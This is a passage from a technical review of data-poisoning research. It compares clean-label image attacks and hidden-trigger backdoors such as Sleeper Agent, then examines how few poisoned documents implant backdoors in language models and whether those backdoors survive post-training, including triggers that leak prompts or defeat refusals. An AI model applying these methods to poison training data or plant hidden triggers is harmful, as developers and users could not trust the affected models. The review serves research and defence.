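| Normalised and augmented data, Adam | 42% | 37% |
| Normalised and augmented data, SGD | 51% | 12% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (no change) |
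| Perturbation bound of 8 | 7% | 80% |
| Extractor pretrained on CIFAR-100 | 16% | 100% |
| Victim's architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% |
| Target image flipped left to right | 7% | 40% |

Both attacks did slightly better on random class pairs than on the pairs used in their original papers, so the original choice of pairs had not inflated the results.

Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) are much harder to poison than those trained with Adam. Their figures support this for Convex Polytope, whose success rate fell from 37% to 12% when they changed only the optimiser. (Their main text gives 19% instead of 12%.) For Poison Frogs, most of the fall in the success rate came from normalising the pixel values and augmenting the images, which reduced it to 42% while Adam was still in use. Changing to SGD then raised it to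 51%, a difference that could be chance.

They made these changes during pretraining, which also raised the small AlexNet's test accuracy from 74% to 82% with Adam and to 86% with SGD. If Poison Frogs exploits imperfect filters, as Shafahi and colleagues believed, a network with better filters should be harder to poison. The augmented AlexNet trained with Adam also fitted only 90% of its training images, down from nearly all, so a victim might fail to learn some of the poisons.

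The CIFAR-100 test was meant to show what happens when the pretraining and fine-tuning data don't overlap. For Poison Frogs, it doesn't isolate that change, because the victim model was also switched to a ResNet-18. The attack had succeeded only 4% of the time against a ResNet-18 with overlapping data, so its 16% success rate in this test is no evidence that separate data protects the victim. Convex Polytope, whose victim was already a ResNet-18, also did better with separate data.

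Flipping the target image left to right doesn't change its content to a human viewer, but it cut Poison Frogs' success rate to 7%, probably because the flipped target no longer lines up with the watermark in the poisons. The original victim models had also never trained on flipped images, so their training didn't specifically encourage them to classify the two versions alike.

Schwarzschild and colleagues used the flip to estimate how well an attack on a physical object might work in a new photograph. They treat the result as an upper bound, but a slightly different camera angle could disturb such a network less than a flip does. The 7% result still suggests that success on one image file may not carry over to the object in it. An attacker who wants a particular bag to pass a scanner can't rely on the scanner taking the same photograph that was used to make the poisons.

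Even the fine-tuning success of Poison Frogs therefore depended on an old and weak architecture, visible changes to the poisons and the exact target image. These tests used end-to-end fine-tuning, however, so they do not apply to the 100% result on dogs and fish with a frozen extractor.

The size of the training set also affected which attack looked better. Schwarzschild and colleagues increased the training set from 500 images to 50,000 while keeping the share of poisons at 1%. Poison Frogs' success rate rose from 46% to 78%, while Convex Polytope's fell from 100% to 26%.

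### The rules of the benchmark

For their benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues set the perturbation bound at 8 and drew 100 random combinations of target and base images, which every attack had to use. The attacker received one trained network, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, and used it to make the poisons.

In the transfer tests, victims retrained only the last layer, on top of a feature extractor trained on CIFAR-100. They used 2,500 CIFAR-10 images (250 per class), including 25 poisons. In the white-box test, the victim used the same extractor as the attacker. In the black-box test, victims used a VGG11 and a MobileNetV2 that the attacker had never seen, and the score is the average of the two.

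In the from-scratch test, the attacker could alter 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The score was the average over a ResNet-18, a MobileNetV2 and a VGG11, each trained on every poisoned set for 200 epochs with SGD and augmentation.

The benchmark also includes similar tests on TinyImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes. The attacker could alter 250 images and had a VGG16 network. The victims trained from scratch were also VGG16 networks, with only 25 trials to save computation.

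Schwarzschild and colleagues state on the benchmark's website that anyone who wants a place on the public leaderboard must put all their poisoned images online. Others can then check the result without making new poisons, which removes one common source of doubt about published success rates.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, white-box | TinyImageNet, black-box | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
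|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.33% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.67% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.33% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Witches' Brew | not run | not run | 26% | not run | not run | 32% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test Witches' Brew in transfer learning because its inventors had not considered that setting. Two clean-label backdoor attacks, tested under the same rules, never succeeded more than 10% of the time.

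Some of the published figures conflict. An appendix to the paper gives lower transfer scores on CIFAR-10 for collision (16% and 3.5%) and Convex Polytope (24% and 4.5%), though the attacks rank in the same order. For collision in the black-box TinyImageNet test, the website gives 32% and the paper gives 2%. The paper's figure is more likely to be right, because the error margin printed with it is the one the researchers used when an attack had fewer than five successes or failures.

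### What the CIFAR-10 scores mean

On CIFAR-10, the three attacks designed for fine-tuning hardly worked on models trained from scratch. Feature collision succeeded with four of its 300 victims, Convex Polytope with two and Bullseye Polytope with seven. A clean ResNet-18 mislabels about 5% of CIFAR-10 test images. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, it would give an image any particular wrong label about 0.6% of the time. Unless such errors were screened out, about two of 300 victims would then count as successes without any poisoning. The feature collision and Convex Polytope results are therefore hard to distinguish from no effect.

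Feature collision was designed for the white-box setting, so its score of 22% there needs a different explanation. The pixel limit probably matters more than a failure to learn the poisons, since last layers trained on this kind of data fitted 99.98% of their training images. The attack worked every time on the dogs and fish with an even stricter limit of 2, but InceptionV3 takes images with nearly 90 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image. Small changes to that many values can add up to a large change in the features.

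When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the 2,500 training images but raised the number of poisons from 25 to 100, the collision attack's white-box score rose to 59%. With 250 poisons it reached 93%, while Convex Polytope reached only 49%. Using 250 poisons, however, means altering every training image in the class.

Attacks on unknown feature extractors worked better when the attacker used several surrogate networks instead of one. With 250 poisons, moving from one network to several architectures raised the black-box score of feature collision from 17% to 69% and that of Convex Polytope from 5% to 37%. The low black-box scores in the main table are therefore for an attacker with a single surrogate and few poisons, and Zhu and colleagues had not intended Convex Polytope to be used that way.

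To find out how many images an attacker might realistically supply, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The most common source supplied between 5 and 14 images, depending on the class, so a budget of 25 out of 250 images in one class is already generous for someone who controls a single website. In a dataset with 1,000 classes of equal size, poisoning a tenth of one class alters only 0.01% of the images.

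### Why Witches' Brew has several scores

Geiping and colleagues ran their own attack on the CIFAR-10 benchmark and reported higher averages than the 26% in the table.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18, run by Schwarzschild and colleagues | 45% | 25% | 8% | 26% |
| One ResNet-18, run by Geiping and colleagues | 45% | 36% | 8% | 29.67% |
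| Four surrogates | 55% | 37% | 7% | 33% |
| Two of each victim architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% | 40.67% |

With one surrogate, the two groups' results differ only on MobileNetV2. The 11-point gap is about 1.7 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

The score rose to 40.67% because the attacker had more help. Using four surrogates improved the score on ResNet-18 but not on VGG11. When Geiping and colleagues used two networks of each architecture, the VGG11 score rose from 8% to 35% and the other two changed little. This attacker knows which three architectures the victims might use. The 40.67% result shows that one set of poisons can work on all three, but it is little evidence of how well the attack would work on an architecture the attacker didn't expect.

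The same method had reached 90% in the earlier comparison of objectives. The gap is smaller for ResNet-18 victims alone, on which the benchmark score is 45%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the pixel limit, which was 16 in the earlier comparison and 8 here. Yang and colleagues found a similar difference when they tested gradient matching at both limits.

Longer training can't explain the lower benchmark score. Victims trained for 200 epochs in the benchmark and 40 in the earlier comparison, but in Yang and colleagues' tests, longer training made the attack more successful.

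The 90% figure also comes from only ten targets, while the benchmark has 100. Geiping and colleagues advised later researchers to draw new targets, preferably more of them, rather than reuse theirs.

### Predicting which targets are easy

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Samples Are Equal*, looked for ways to predict, without running an attack, how hard a target is to poison. They used the benchmark's code but gave the attacker full knowledge of the clean training data, the architecture and the training procedure, so their success rates are for a stronger attacker than most real ones. The paper is the first version of the study that contains the 900 attacks on aeroplanes, and some of the results below come from its later revision.

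Their main measure is ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), which records how consistently clean networks classify the target during training:

$$\text{EPA}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f_{m,n}(x_t)=y_t\}$$

Here $f_{m,n}$ is the $m$-th network after $n$ epochs, $y_t$ is the target's correct label, and the indicator is 1 when the network gives that label and 0 otherwise. On CIFAR-10, the average covers 100 networks, each trained from different random weights for 40 epochs. An image with an EPA of 0.9 got its correct label in 90% of the 4,000 checks, one per network per epoch.

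They then took the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest from every class, and ran gradient matching on each image with each of the nine wrong labels. They trained eight victim models per attack, for a total of 72,000 training runs. Among aeroplanes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the high-EPA images and 94% on the low-EPA ones. One car that clean networks almost always recognised received the adversarial label 22% of the time, while a car they almost never recognised received it 99% of the time.

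Some of these attacks would have succeeded without any poison, because the clean network already gave the image the adversarial label in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and wrong label. Xu and colleagues removed those cases when they compared the labels for each class, and other studies that include badly classified targets should do the same.

The size of the gap also depends on the choice of extreme images. In a random sample of 200 aeroplanes, the correlation between EPA and the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, so EPA accounted for about 2% of the variation. EPA predicted the success of Bullseye Polytope better, with a correlation of −0.51. EPA can be used to identify groups of very easy and very hard images, but it poorly predicts how well gradient matching will work on an ordinary image.

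The finished network's confidence alone can be a misleading guide to how vulnerable an image is, because it leaves out how the image was classified during training. In one test with aeroplanes, Xu and colleagues chose lower-EPA images that the finished network classified with at least 98% confidence. Gradient matching succeeded on 91% of its attempts with these images, compared with 47% for high-EPA images, which the network classified with, if anything, slightly less confidence.

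Hard targets remained difficult even with a larger budget. For the ten hardest images, raising the poisoned share of the training set from 1% to 5% (2,500 images) increased the success rate only from 64% to 73%. The attack did about as well on the ten easiest images with just 0.1% of the training set poisoned (50 images), succeeding 70% of the time.

EPA doesn't take the adversarial label into account. For that, Xu and colleagues used the step size $\delta$ described in the discussion of gradient matching, along with a lower bound on the budget from earlier work by Lu, Kamath and Yu. Suppose training ends at weights $w$ where the total gradient is zero. If $\rho$ is the number of poisons per clean image, and $g_c$ and $g_p$ are the average gradients of the clean images and the poisons, then

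$$g_c+\rho\,g_p=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w\cdot g_c=-\rho\,w\cdot g_p$$

For a linear classifier with $c$ classes and cross-entropy loss, $-w\cdot g_p$ can't exceed $W\big((c-1)/e\big)$, whatever the poisons look like. Here $W$ is Lambert's function, which returns the $x$ for which $xe^x$ has a given value. The attacker therefore needs at least

$$\rho\;\geq\;\tau=\max\left\{\frac{w\cdot g_c}{W\big((c-1)/e\big)},\,0\right\}$$

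With ten classes, the denominator is about 1.1. The numerator is large when the clean images push the network strongly away from the weights the attacker wants, so the attacker needs more poisons to keep it at those weights.

Xu and colleagues computed $\tau$ for deep networks, where this argument does not guarantee the bound, and took $w$ from the single step that defines $\delta$. The class averages were between 0.04% and 0.34%, all below the 1% budget, so the average $\tau$ never ruled out an attack and was useful only for ranking labels. In eight of the ten classes, the hardest adversarial label had a higher $\tau$ than the easiest. $\tau$ varied so much between images that its standard deviation was usually larger than its average.

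They argue that researchers should test attacks on the hardest targets, because random samples include many easy ones. That is a sensible way to test what an attack can do against any image the attacker might choose. Defenders have more reason to worry about the easiest targets, which an average over random images also hides.

### The exception on TinyImageNet

On TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44%) against networks trained from scratch, and Witches' Brew succeeded in eight. The difference is smaller than its standard error, so these results don't show that Bullseye Polytope is the better attack. Bullseye Polytope was designed for fine-tuning and wasn't expected to work against networks trained from scratch, but its success rate is far too high to be explained by a few chance errors.

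Later tests found the same thing. Bullseye succeeded in six of 20 undefended trials reported in *SAGE*. In the revised version of their study, Xu and colleagues attacked images from one TinyImageNet class with two adversarial labels. The average success rate across all their groups of targets was about 62% for Bullseye and 67% for gradient matching.

One possible explanation is the share of the class that was poisoned. A TinyImageNet class has 500 training images, so the benchmark's 250 poisons made up half of the class with the adversarial label, while its 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 made up a tenth. When half of a class's training images are altered, the network might rely on features that the poisons share with the target. But Xu and colleagues poisoned only 0.05% of the training set, or about 50 images, which is also a tenth of a class, so a very large share is not necessary, at least in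 their setting. Their pixel limit may have been looser than the benchmark's, since gradient matching also did much better in their CIFAR-10 tests than in the benchmark.

The architecture could also matter. The victim and the attacker's surrogate were both VGG16, which lacks the shortcut connections that let a ResNet pass information around its layers. Bullseye's score of 1% against VGG11 victims on CIFAR-10 doesn't rule this out, because the attacker's surrogate there was a ResNet-18. Xu and colleagues ran a better test with VGG-13 on CIFAR-10. Bullseye succeeded about two thirds of the time on the low-EPA images but failed on almost all those in the middle and all the high-EPA ones, so a VGG network alone evidently doesn't make ordinary CIFAR-10 targets vulnerable.

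Clean VGG16 networks classify only 59% of TinyImageNet test images correctly, compared with about 95% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A third possibility, therefore, is that many TinyImageNet targets resemble the low-EPA images on CIFAR-10, which Bullseye could poison from scratch. Yet within TinyImageNet, EPA did not predict which targets were easy to poison. Bullseye did best on the highest-EPA images for one adversarial label and on the lowest-EPA images for the other. Xu and colleagues suspect that EPA becomes unreliable when a network has only 500 examples per class and learns them poorly.

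Weakly classified targets also can't be the whole explanation, because feature collision succeeded only once in the benchmark's 25 trials and Convex Polytope never did. Something about matching the average of the poisons' features must have helped. The benchmark changed the dataset, the number of classes, the image size, the share of the class poisoned and the architecture all at once, so its results can't be used to tell which changes mattered. Running Bullseye on TinyImageNet with a ResNet-18 and several budgets would separate some of these causes.

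## Hidden-trigger backdoors and Sleeper Agent

If feature collisions fail against models trained from scratch because training changes the feature extractor, other attacks that depend on collisions should also fail against such models. Two backdoor attacks can be used to test this. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) uses collisions to plant a backdoor without showing the trigger in any training image. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) has the same goal but uses gradient matching and targets models trained from random weights.

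The trigger in both attacks is a small coloured patch. Suppose the attacker wants dogs to pass as cats whenever the patch is in the picture. Dogs are then the target class, "cat" is the adversarial label, and the poisons are slightly altered pictures of cats, correctly labelled "cat". (Both papers use "target" for the cats.)

### Colliding with triggered images

Write $T(x)$ for the image $x$ with the patch pasted on. For a dog $x_t$ and a cat $x_b$, Saha and colleagues look for the poison

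$$x_p=\arg\min_x \|f(x)-f(T(x_t))\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x-x_b\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The hidden-trigger attack uses the Poison Frogs objective, with a patched dog as the target and a bound on the perturbation instead of a penalty. The poison looks like a cat and doesn't contain the patch, but its feature representation is that of a patched dog.

One such poison is based on one picture of a dog, with the patch in one position, but the attacker wants the backdoor to work on dogs they have never seen. Saha and colleagues therefore optimise 100 poisons together. In each round, they draw 100 dog pictures, paste the patch at random positions, pair each picture with a different poison that is close to it in feature space, and move each poison one step towards its paired picture.

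The victim froze all but the last layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, then trained a new last layer to tell two ImageNet classes apart. The training set had 800 clean images per class plus 100 poisons with a perturbation bound of 16, and the trigger patch covered less than 2% of a test image. Across ten random pairs of classes, the attack succeeded on about 56% of patched images, and accuracy on clean images was 98%.

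Hiding the trigger barely changed the attack's success rate. When Saha and colleagues put the patched images themselves into the training set under the wrong label, as in BadNets, success was 58% with 100 poisons and 78% with 400. The hidden version reached 56% and 79%. This is expected with a frozen feature extractor, because a poison whose features exactly match those of a patched image gives the last layer the same input.

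### When more of the network trains

Saha and colleagues expected the attack to weaken if the victim retrained more layers. To test this, they moved the collision to the output of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Success was about 50% when the victim retrained only the last layer and 35% when the victim retrained all three fully connected layers from random weights.

The convolutional layers stayed frozen in both cases, so an exact collision would have survived. The success rate probably dropped because three layers can separate images with close but not identical features, which one layer often can't do. But the attack still worked on a third of the images when the three layers started from random values, so it can work despite random weights above the collision. The experiment didn't test changes to the layers below the collision.

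Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the attack on models trained from scratch. With 500 poisons and a bound of 8, it succeeded against none of the 100 ResNet-18 models, four of the 100 MobileNetV2 models and one of the 100 VGG11 models. They report an average of 2.67%, but these figures average 1.67%. Souri and colleagues allowed a bound of 16 and measured an average success rate of 4.09% on the same three architectures.

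These failures fit the explanation but are weaker evidence than they seem, because the attack also struggled against modern networks with frozen extractors. When Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the original CIFAR-10 setting, the attack succeeded in 69% of trials on a modified AlexNet, but only 18% on a ResNet-18 and 2% when the victim's architecture differed from the attacker's. In the benchmark's white-box test, it succeeded in 10% of trials. With success rates this low, retraining the whole network can't reduce them much further. A better test of the explanation is to keep the hidden trigger and replace the collision with something else.

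### Matching the gradient of triggered images

Sleeper Agent keeps the cosine objective of Witches' Brew and changes the gradient that the poisons have to match. Instead of the gradient of one mislabelled target, the attacker uses the average over $K$ patched training images from the target class:

$$a(\theta)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(T(x_k);\theta),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big)$$

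In the example, this is the gradient from patched dog pictures labelled "cat". The attacker alters cat pictures until training on them would push the weights in the same direction.

This probably works because patched dogs share a class and a patch, so their gradients have a large part in common, which the poisons' gradients can match. Witches' Brew did much worse with several targets than with one, but those targets were unrelated images.

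Gradient matching alone succeeded on 34% of patched images against ResNet-18 victims trained from scratch, with a poisoning budget of 1% and a perturbation bound of 16. In a separate experiment with the same architecture, budget and bound, the hidden-trigger collision succeeded on 3.5%, so changing the objective makes a large difference by itself. Two additions raised gradient matching's success rate to 85%.

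The first addition is a better choice of base images. Witches' Brew picks them at random, whereas Sleeper Agent picks the cats with the largest training gradients at the surrogate's weights. The cosine objective ignores gradient size, so well-aligned poisons can still have too little effect on training. Choosing images with large gradients makes this less likely. It may also reduce the number of useless poisons, which Yang and colleagues found to be the large majority in gradient matching with randomly chosen images.

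### Why the surrogate trains on the poisons

Sleeper Agent's second addition is retraining the surrogate. In Witches' Brew, the attacker computes every gradient on a surrogate trained only on clean images. The victim's network also trains on the poisons, and their influence changes as it learns to fit them.

In the two-pixel network, training on a poison labelled "frog" moves its feature from 2 to $-1$, and the probability of "airplane" falls from 0.88 to 0.27. The poison's gradient in the first layer shrinks in the same proportion. With hundreds of poisons, those the network has already learned contribute little to the summed gradient, so the others determine its direction. A sum that matched well on a clean surrogate may therefore point in a different direction once the victim has learned some of the poisons. The attacker can't detect this with a surrogate that never trains on them.

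Souri and colleagues pause the 250 updates four times, at equal intervals, to retrain the surrogate for 40 epochs on the training set with the current poisons in it. They then continue altering the poisons using the new weights. If the surrogate has learned to fit the altered cats without becoming more likely to classify patched dogs as cats, the gradients no longer match, and the next 50 updates can correct the poisons.

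| Version of the attack (ResNet-18, 1% budget, bound of 16) | Success |
|---|---|
| Patch always in the bottom-right corner | 19.25% (±3.01) |
| Patch at random positions | 33.95% (±4.57) |
| Random positions and retraining | 59.42% (±5.78) |
| Random positions and selected base images | 63.49% (±6.13) |
| All three | 85.27% (±5.90) |

Adding more clean surrogates only partly substitutes for retraining. With selected base images, four surrogates trained on clean data reached 75%, and one surrogate retrained four times reached 85%, for a similar amount of surrogate training (160 and 200 epochs, respectively). Four retrained surrogates reached 88%. The standard errors are 4 to 6 points, so retraining is probably, but not certainly, better than the ensemble. With one surrogate, two retrainings gave 71% and eight gave 86%, little more than the 85% from four.

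MetaPoison makes this result harder to interpret, because its surrogates also train on the poisons during crafting, yet the poisons overfitted when there was only one surrogate. One difference is that MetaPoison updates the poisons after every epoch, so the poisons and surrogate change together, while Sleeper Agent keeps the surrogate fixed for 50 poison updates and then retrains it at length. Souri and colleagues don't test whether this difference explains the contrast.

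Souri and colleagues measured how well the gradients stayed aligned while a victim trained. They compared the adversarial gradient with the gradient of the poisons alone. This is a more direct check than the one in Witches' Brew, which used the gradient of whole batches of mostly clean images. Alignment was much better for poisons made with selection and retraining than without them, so the additions improve alignment on a network the attacker has never seen.

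### Budgets, bounds and ImageNet

The success rate for Sleeper Agent is the share of patched test images from the target class that receive the adversarial label. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the victim had the same architecture as the surrogate but different random weights. The attack's success rate was 85% on ResNet-18, 75% on VGG11 and 73% on MobileNetV2, and overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.3 points.

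On ResNet-18, Sleeper Agent's success rate was 25% with 50 poisons (0.1% of the training set), 50% with 100 and 72% with 250. The perturbation bound mattered about as much. With 500 poisons, success fell from 85% at a bound of 16 to 63% at 12 and 37% at 8. Saha and colleagues had found that, with a frozen feature extractor, raising the bound from 8 to 32 increased success only from 54% to 58%. A feature vector may be easier to match than a whole network's gradient, which would explain the difference.

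Success also varied widely around the averages. With four retrainings, it exceeded 95% in most trials, so the remaining trials must have gone much worse. Souri and colleagues point out that some classes contain large objects that dominate the image even with a patch on it. The patch covers 8 by 8 pixels of a 32-by-32 image. A 6-by-6 patch gave only 65% success, even with a looser bound of 20.

The poisons can come from more than one class. When the attacker chose the images with the longest gradients from all ten classes, the attack succeeded 42% of the time with a 1% budget and 67% with a 3% budget. A collision could hardly work this way, because a dog picture labelled "dog" that collides with a patched dog only teaches the network the correct answer.

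On ImageNet, the attacker altered 0.05% of the training set with a perturbation bound of 16 and retrained the surrogate twice. The attack succeeded on 44% of patched images with ResNet-18 and 41% with MobileNetV2, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The ResNet-18 success rate fell to 22% without retraining and to 28% with a bound of 8.

A defender can't find the patch by inspecting the training data, because no training image contains it. Neural Cleanse, a defence that tries to reconstruct a trigger from the trained model, did not flag the backdoored class in any trial. Activation clustering cut the attack's success rate to 15%, but the model's accuracy fell to 72%.

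### Unknown architectures

Poisons made on a single ResNet-18 lost most of their effect on other architectures, even with retraining. They succeeded on 29% of patched images with MobileNetV2 and 32% with VGG11.

Using an ensemble of surrogate models made the attack more successful. When Souri and colleagues crafted poisons without retraining, on four surrogates that excluded the victim's architecture, the success rate was 63% on ResNet-18, 42% on MobileNetV2 and 55% on VGG11. With six surrogates that included the victim's architecture, the average rose from 54% to 73%.

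An attacker who doesn't know the architecture can therefore still plant a hidden backdoor about half the time, at least on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 16. Poisons made on a VGG11 reached 57% on ResNet-18, almost twice the rate of poisons made on ResNet-18 and tested on VGG11.

### A visible patch under a correct label

The clean-label backdoor in Turner, Tsipras and Mądry's *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (2018, revised 2019) worked on models trained from scratch, without feature collision. Its poisons are the hard-to-classify images described earlier, with a visible 3-by-3 pattern in a corner.

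Turner and colleagues checked that the network relied on the pattern by tracking 300 poisoned images of cars through training. The network fitted these images at least as well as clean ones, but its loss on the same images without the pattern stayed high to the end.

The kind of alteration matters too. Blending an image towards another class with a generative model worked less well than adversarial perturbations, which add features of a wrong class. Turner and colleagues suggest that blended images are too blurred to contain much evidence against their label, so the model can fit them with a weak link between pattern and label, but at test time the pattern has to outweigh a clear image of something else. Consistent with this, adding a little random noise to the poisons strengthened the attack, while adding a lot made it fail.

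The attacker computes the perturbations on a separate network, which can be quite unlike the victim's. Perturbations from a VGG-type network trained on a different dataset still did far better than stamping the pattern on unaltered images. Any network can learn to detect the pattern because it is in the pixels, so the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's features, even though the labels are as correct as in Poison Frogs. The restriction to fine-tuning therefore comes from hiding the attack in a feature collision rather than from the correct labels themselves.

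The attack succeeds far less often when its changes to images are harder to see. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced it from scratch with 500 poisons and an 86% success rate, which fell to 10% when they lowered the bound on pixel changes from 16 to 8. In their benchmark, which also limits the patch to pixel changes of at most 8, it succeeded 1% of the time. Souri and colleagues limited the patch's pixel changes to 16 and measured a 3.7% success rate.

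The bound is only part of the reason for these low scores, because the victims in both tests also flipped and cropped their training images. In a separate test by Schwarzschild and colleagues, just normalising and augmenting the data reduced the 86% to 1%. Turner and colleagues had already found that augmentation defeats a pattern in one corner. They solved this by repeating the pattern in all four corners, after which augmentation increased the success rate. The benchmark allows only one 5-by-5 patch, so an attack cannot repeat the pattern this way.

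Turner and colleagues reduced the strength of the four-corner pattern to 16 levels and still succeeded with 300 poisons against augmented training. They put the faint pattern in the training images and a full-strength one in the test images. Whenever the faint pattern fooled the model on more than 20% of test images, the full-strength one fooled it on nearly all of them. But they limited the other perturbations only by their total size, so individual pixels could change by more than 16 levels.

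The later *Checkerboard* (2026) uses a fixed pattern that the attacker computes from a formula, without a surrogate or any training data. It reports success of up to 95.72% on CIFAR-10 with 20 correctly labelled poisons and a pixel limit of 10, so a tight limit does not by itself rule out a clean-label backdoor.

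## Language models: poisoning before and during fine-tuning

Training a language model on a document raises the probability it gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) after the tokens before it. Every document therefore supplies its own labels, and nobody checks the text against separate ones. An attacker who wants a model to answer a certain phrase with nonsense can write the phrase, follow it with nonsense and put the text online. This is the text equivalent of adding a mislabelled target to the training set, so text poisons usually don't need a feature collision.

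The clean and poisoned training stages also come in a different order. In Poison Frogs, the victim started with a clean network and fine-tuned it on poisoned data. A language-model developer usually pretrains a network from random weights on huge amounts of web text, then fine-tunes it on smaller and better-checked data. This second stage, called post-training, begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. It often continues with preference training, which teaches the model to favour the answers people liked better, and sometimes with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. An outsider can most easily tamper with the web text, so the attack depends on the poisoned behaviour surviving all the clean training that follows.

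### How many documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities ran the largest test of pretraining poisons up to that time, described in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

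Souly and colleagues tried to implant a very simple behaviour, in which the model was to produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared. Each poisoned document was ordinary text followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data and trained three models for each combination.

An attack counted as successful if perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict, rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

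Model size and the amount of clean text grew together, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Larger models also learn more from each example, which could have made up for the dilution. In other tests, the same group kept the model fixed. They trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the poisons worked about as well. They also resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to teach it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisons' share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisons the model was trained on.

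A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger. In the image attacks, the network learned to recognise the target's true class from many clean images, which counteracted the poisons. A language model learns very little from ordinary web pages about what should follow a phrase that doesn't occur in them, so adding more pages does little to undo the association.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to poisoned text depends on both model size and how far training has progressed. Its scaling curves use clean validation text, so they measure damage to the model's general performance and do not directly test the claim about backdoors.

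### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate for a given number of poisoned examples.

The same pattern held for GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make the model switch to German in more than 80% of triggered answers, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Fifty poisoned examples are 5% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% of the largest.

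Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to these results in which the number of poisons needed in fine-tuning grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. The formulas are rough at best. The one for GPT-3.5-turbo predicts 80% success with 32 to 37 poisons, but they measured 50 to 90.

The number of poisons needed is constant only if the victim's training settings stay the same. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate for GPT-3.5-turbo to a sixteenth, it rose from 20 to 90. The order of the examples also mattered. When all the poisons came first and enough clean examples followed, the attack's success rate on Llama fell almost to zero.

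Training from random weights does not protect a model against openly written backdoors, and a few hundred poisoned examples or fewer can be enough to implant one during either pretraining or fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on clean data can weaken the backdoor, and most models go through some fine-tuning of this kind after pretraining.

### Whether the behaviour survives post-training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, gave the first direct evidence on this. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They tried four attacks:

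- The gibberish backdoor survived almost intact, with up to 100% of triggered answers still gibberish.
- A second backdoor made the model repeat its own prompt, which could contain private instructions. In models with more than a billion parameters, it leaked more text than a handwritten request did from clean models.
- A third attack had no trigger and made models favour one product over another or believe a false comparison. A measurable bias remained after post-training.
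- The fourth was meant to make models answer harmful requests after a trigger. It didn't make them measurably less safe, though the trigger often made their answers incoherent.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the fourth behaviour. Another possible explanation is that the models learned little about the trigger from the poisons. Souly and colleagues point out that a pretrained model, before any safety training, already tends to continue a harmful request with a harmful answer. It would learn little about the trigger from poisons that demonstrate this, just as a network learns little from an image it already classifies correctly. In the Llama experiment, by contrast, the fine-tuning data contained refusals of similar requests without the trigger, so only the trigger could explain the difference.

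The gibberish attack still worked after post-training when poisons made up only 0.001% of the data, or one million tokens in a set of 100 billion. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so they could not tell whether the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned data or the absolute amount.

Souly and colleagues found that language-switching backdoors persisted much less. As a stand-in for safety training, they fine-tuned their poisoned models on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo but did not remove it. In Pythia, 2,000 examples cut the success rate almost to zero. But this training directly opposed the implanted behaviour, and a real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to train against. The result therefore probably overstates how well ordinary post-training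 would work. Souly and colleagues say that they did not test realistic post-training.

Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that backdoors could survive safety training, particularly in larger models. But they inserted the backdoors deliberately through fine-tuning, so their results did not show what an outsider could do through web text.

### A backdoor that runs a command

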